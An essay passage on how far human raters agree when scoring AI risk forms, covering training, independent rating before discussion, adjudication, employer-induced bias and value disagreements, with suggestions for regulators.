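The best-supported kind of training is frame-of-reference training, in which people rate practice cases and then see the ratings that experts agreed on and the reasons for them. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that it made ratings of work performance more accurate by about half a standard deviation. That is a worthwhile gain, but much of the research took place in laboratories, and work performance is easier to observe than the risk of an AI system.

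Studies of AI ratings offer weaker support. The two annotators in Im's study agreed on 65.0% of labels before a recalibration and 74.2% after it, but the study had no comparison pair that skipped the recalibration. Agreement among the psychiatrists was still poor after 90 minutes of joint practice. Jafari and colleagues suspect that longer sessions would mostly have taught them to conform to each other. Training two groups separately and comparing ratings between them would test this. If agreement rises within each group but not between them, the raters have learned to conform to their own group.

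Training also has limits. Prison staff in Minnesota scored a reoffending form with ICCs of 0.81 to 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent, but according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, scores that a computer compiled directly from records predicted reoffending better. In its brief, the Bureau suggests replacing some judgements with recorded facts, such as by counting a prisoner's visits instead of asking whether he or she is a "social isolate". The software company could likewise use its own logs to calculate the share of applications that recruiters open, so nobody would need training to estimate it.

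Designers can push too hard for agreement between raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers in Los Angeles who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team worked hard to get high agreement and succeeded, but its rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

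### Rating alone, then talking

Raters should record their own answers before they discuss a case. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. When students could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. A risk form filled in at a meeting may show the same false agreement, particularly if the most senior person speaks first.

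Discussion is still useful after annotators have labelled separately. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators separately labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts, settled 21 of these by talking and used what they learned to improve the guidelines. A third annotator decided the other ten. The two then disagreed another 283 times on posts that moderators had acted on or that were close to breaking the rules, mostly about rudeness, intolerance and threats. The new guidelines therefore still left a great deal open, though these posts were harder, so the disagreements don't show that the guidelines failed.

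A third annotator settled all 283 disagreements. This process, called adjudication, gives each case one final label but doesn't make the raters more reliable. Another adjudicator might have decided many of the 283 differently, and readers couldn't tell that from the published labels. A majority vote doesn't always help either. In one set of ratings in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), three people gave three different scores to about a fifth of the items, which left no majority.

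Adjudication is more informative if the adjudicator has to justify the result from the rules. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a study of content moderation, the adjudicator identifies the relevant evidence, then checks which rules it triggers, then determines the outcome. The majority view doesn't count, and the researchers remove a case if the policy supports no stable reading. That works for a research dataset, but a regulator can't exclude a vendor's product from assessment because the law is unclear, so it should use such cases to identify rules to rewrite.

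Every tester should keep the raters' original labels after adjudication, as Im did, because nobody can calculate how far the raters agreed without them. A regulator that relies on adjudication should also test it by sending the same 20 disputed systems to two panels and counting how often they reach the same decision.

### When the rater's employer prefers an answer

None of these fixes deals with a rater who has a reason to prefer one result. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two widely used risk forms, using the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

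The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The effect was weaker on the form that relied more on criminal records and less on judgement.

The deception was necessary because lawyers in real trials look for experts likely to favour their side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. A difference between opposing experts in court could come entirely from that choice. Random assignment rules this out, so the experts' belief about who was paying them must have changed the scores. The experts were experienced professionals using established forms, and nobody had asked them to bias their answers.

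A vendor's lawyer who rates the company's own product has a much stronger interest in the result than an expert on a short contract, so the effect on AI risk ratings could be larger, though it could be smaller if the form asks mainly for facts that others can check. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with AI risk forms, but the regulator could easily add it to its test by telling half the raters that the vendor had hired them and the other half that a public authority had.

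Adding more raters from the same company would not help, because their ratings are all biased in the same direction. An outside assessor helps less if the vendor chooses and pays them, much like the experts in Murrie and colleagues' study. A better system would have an authority assign assessors at random from a list and pay them from a common fund. Where self-assessment remains, as it does under the AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, the authority can have independent raters repeat a random sample of the vendors' ratings. It can then estimate how much lower the vendors' ratings are on average, if they are lower.

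### Disagreement over values

Some raters will still disagree about how much a harm matters even when they have the same facts, understand the rule and have nothing to gain. For example, one may think that hiding 200 applicants on later pages is a serious wrong, while another considers it an ordinary part of hiring. Researchers who study safety ratings are divided over whether to preserve such disagreement or settle it.

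Jafari and colleagues want to preserve the disagreement between raters. They argue that an average of conflicting ratings may match no expert's actual view, and that adjudication would force one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible philosophy when there is no correct answer. They recommend that raters state their general approach before they start, that researchers report ratings by approach, and that strong disagreement lead to extra human review. Asking beforehand also helps because a stated approach that predicts someone's later ratings is better evidence of a real philosophy than an explanation given afterwards. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that combining everyone's ratings can be unfair to smaller groups by erasing their safety concerns.

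Rastogi and colleagues provide some of the best data on such groups. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Black raters tended to find images more harmful to themselves than White raters did. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 means no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. These differences are real but far too small to explain an agreement of only 0.24.

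Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the requests explained 27%. Much of the disagreement must therefore have other sources. Some may come from personal values that the questionnaires missed, but some probably comes from misreading and carelessness, and that part isn't worth preserving. *NUTMEG*, a statistical method from 2025, is designed to filter out careless labels while keeping genuine differences between groups.

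The question can also change how much groups differ. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful other people would find an image, the figure for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the one for women and men from 0.55 to 0.52. A form that asks only whether something is "harmful" leaves each rater to decide whose view counts. Specifying whose view to use would remove some disagreement without asking anyone to change their values.

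The case for resolving disagreement is strongest when a rating has legal consequences. Two vendors with the same ranking tool should have the same duties, whatever their raters' values. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal systems cope with rules that people read differently. Agencies turn vague laws into detailed regulations, courts follow earlier decisions, and American judges can strike down a rule that is too vague to guide behaviour. The paper tests two similar remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous rules and prescribing a method of interpretation each led to more consistent judgements of whether a response complied. AI models made these judgements, so people may respond differently. Rewriting a rule may also increase consistency by changing what the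 rule requires.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. For example, if a form defines "serious harm" as losing a job offer, losing the chance of an interview doesn't count as serious. A designer can present such a choice as a technical improvement, but someone with public authority should make it openly.

Kraus and Kroll sensibly suggest treating disagreement according to the type of question. If anyone can see the answer, such as whether a tool displays a score, disagreement is an error to correct. If the answer depends on people's beliefs and experience, researchers should expect a range of answers and record it. Many questions on AI risk forms mix the two types, which is another reason to ask for the facts separately.

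When a form triggers duties, the regulator can record the raters' disagreement and still settle the category. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends reporting the spread of ratings, the raters' training and the design of their form alongside the agreement statistic. The file on the ranking tool might record that seven of twelve raters chose "high", and that the other five accepted the same facts but considered a lost interview a minor harm. The regulator would then rule on how serious that harm is, publish its reasons and apply the ruling to the next vendor with a similar tool. If later raters still split seven to five after reading the ruling, it was not clear enough. If they follow it but object to it, the ruling has worked, and the five who disagreed have a specific decision to challenge.
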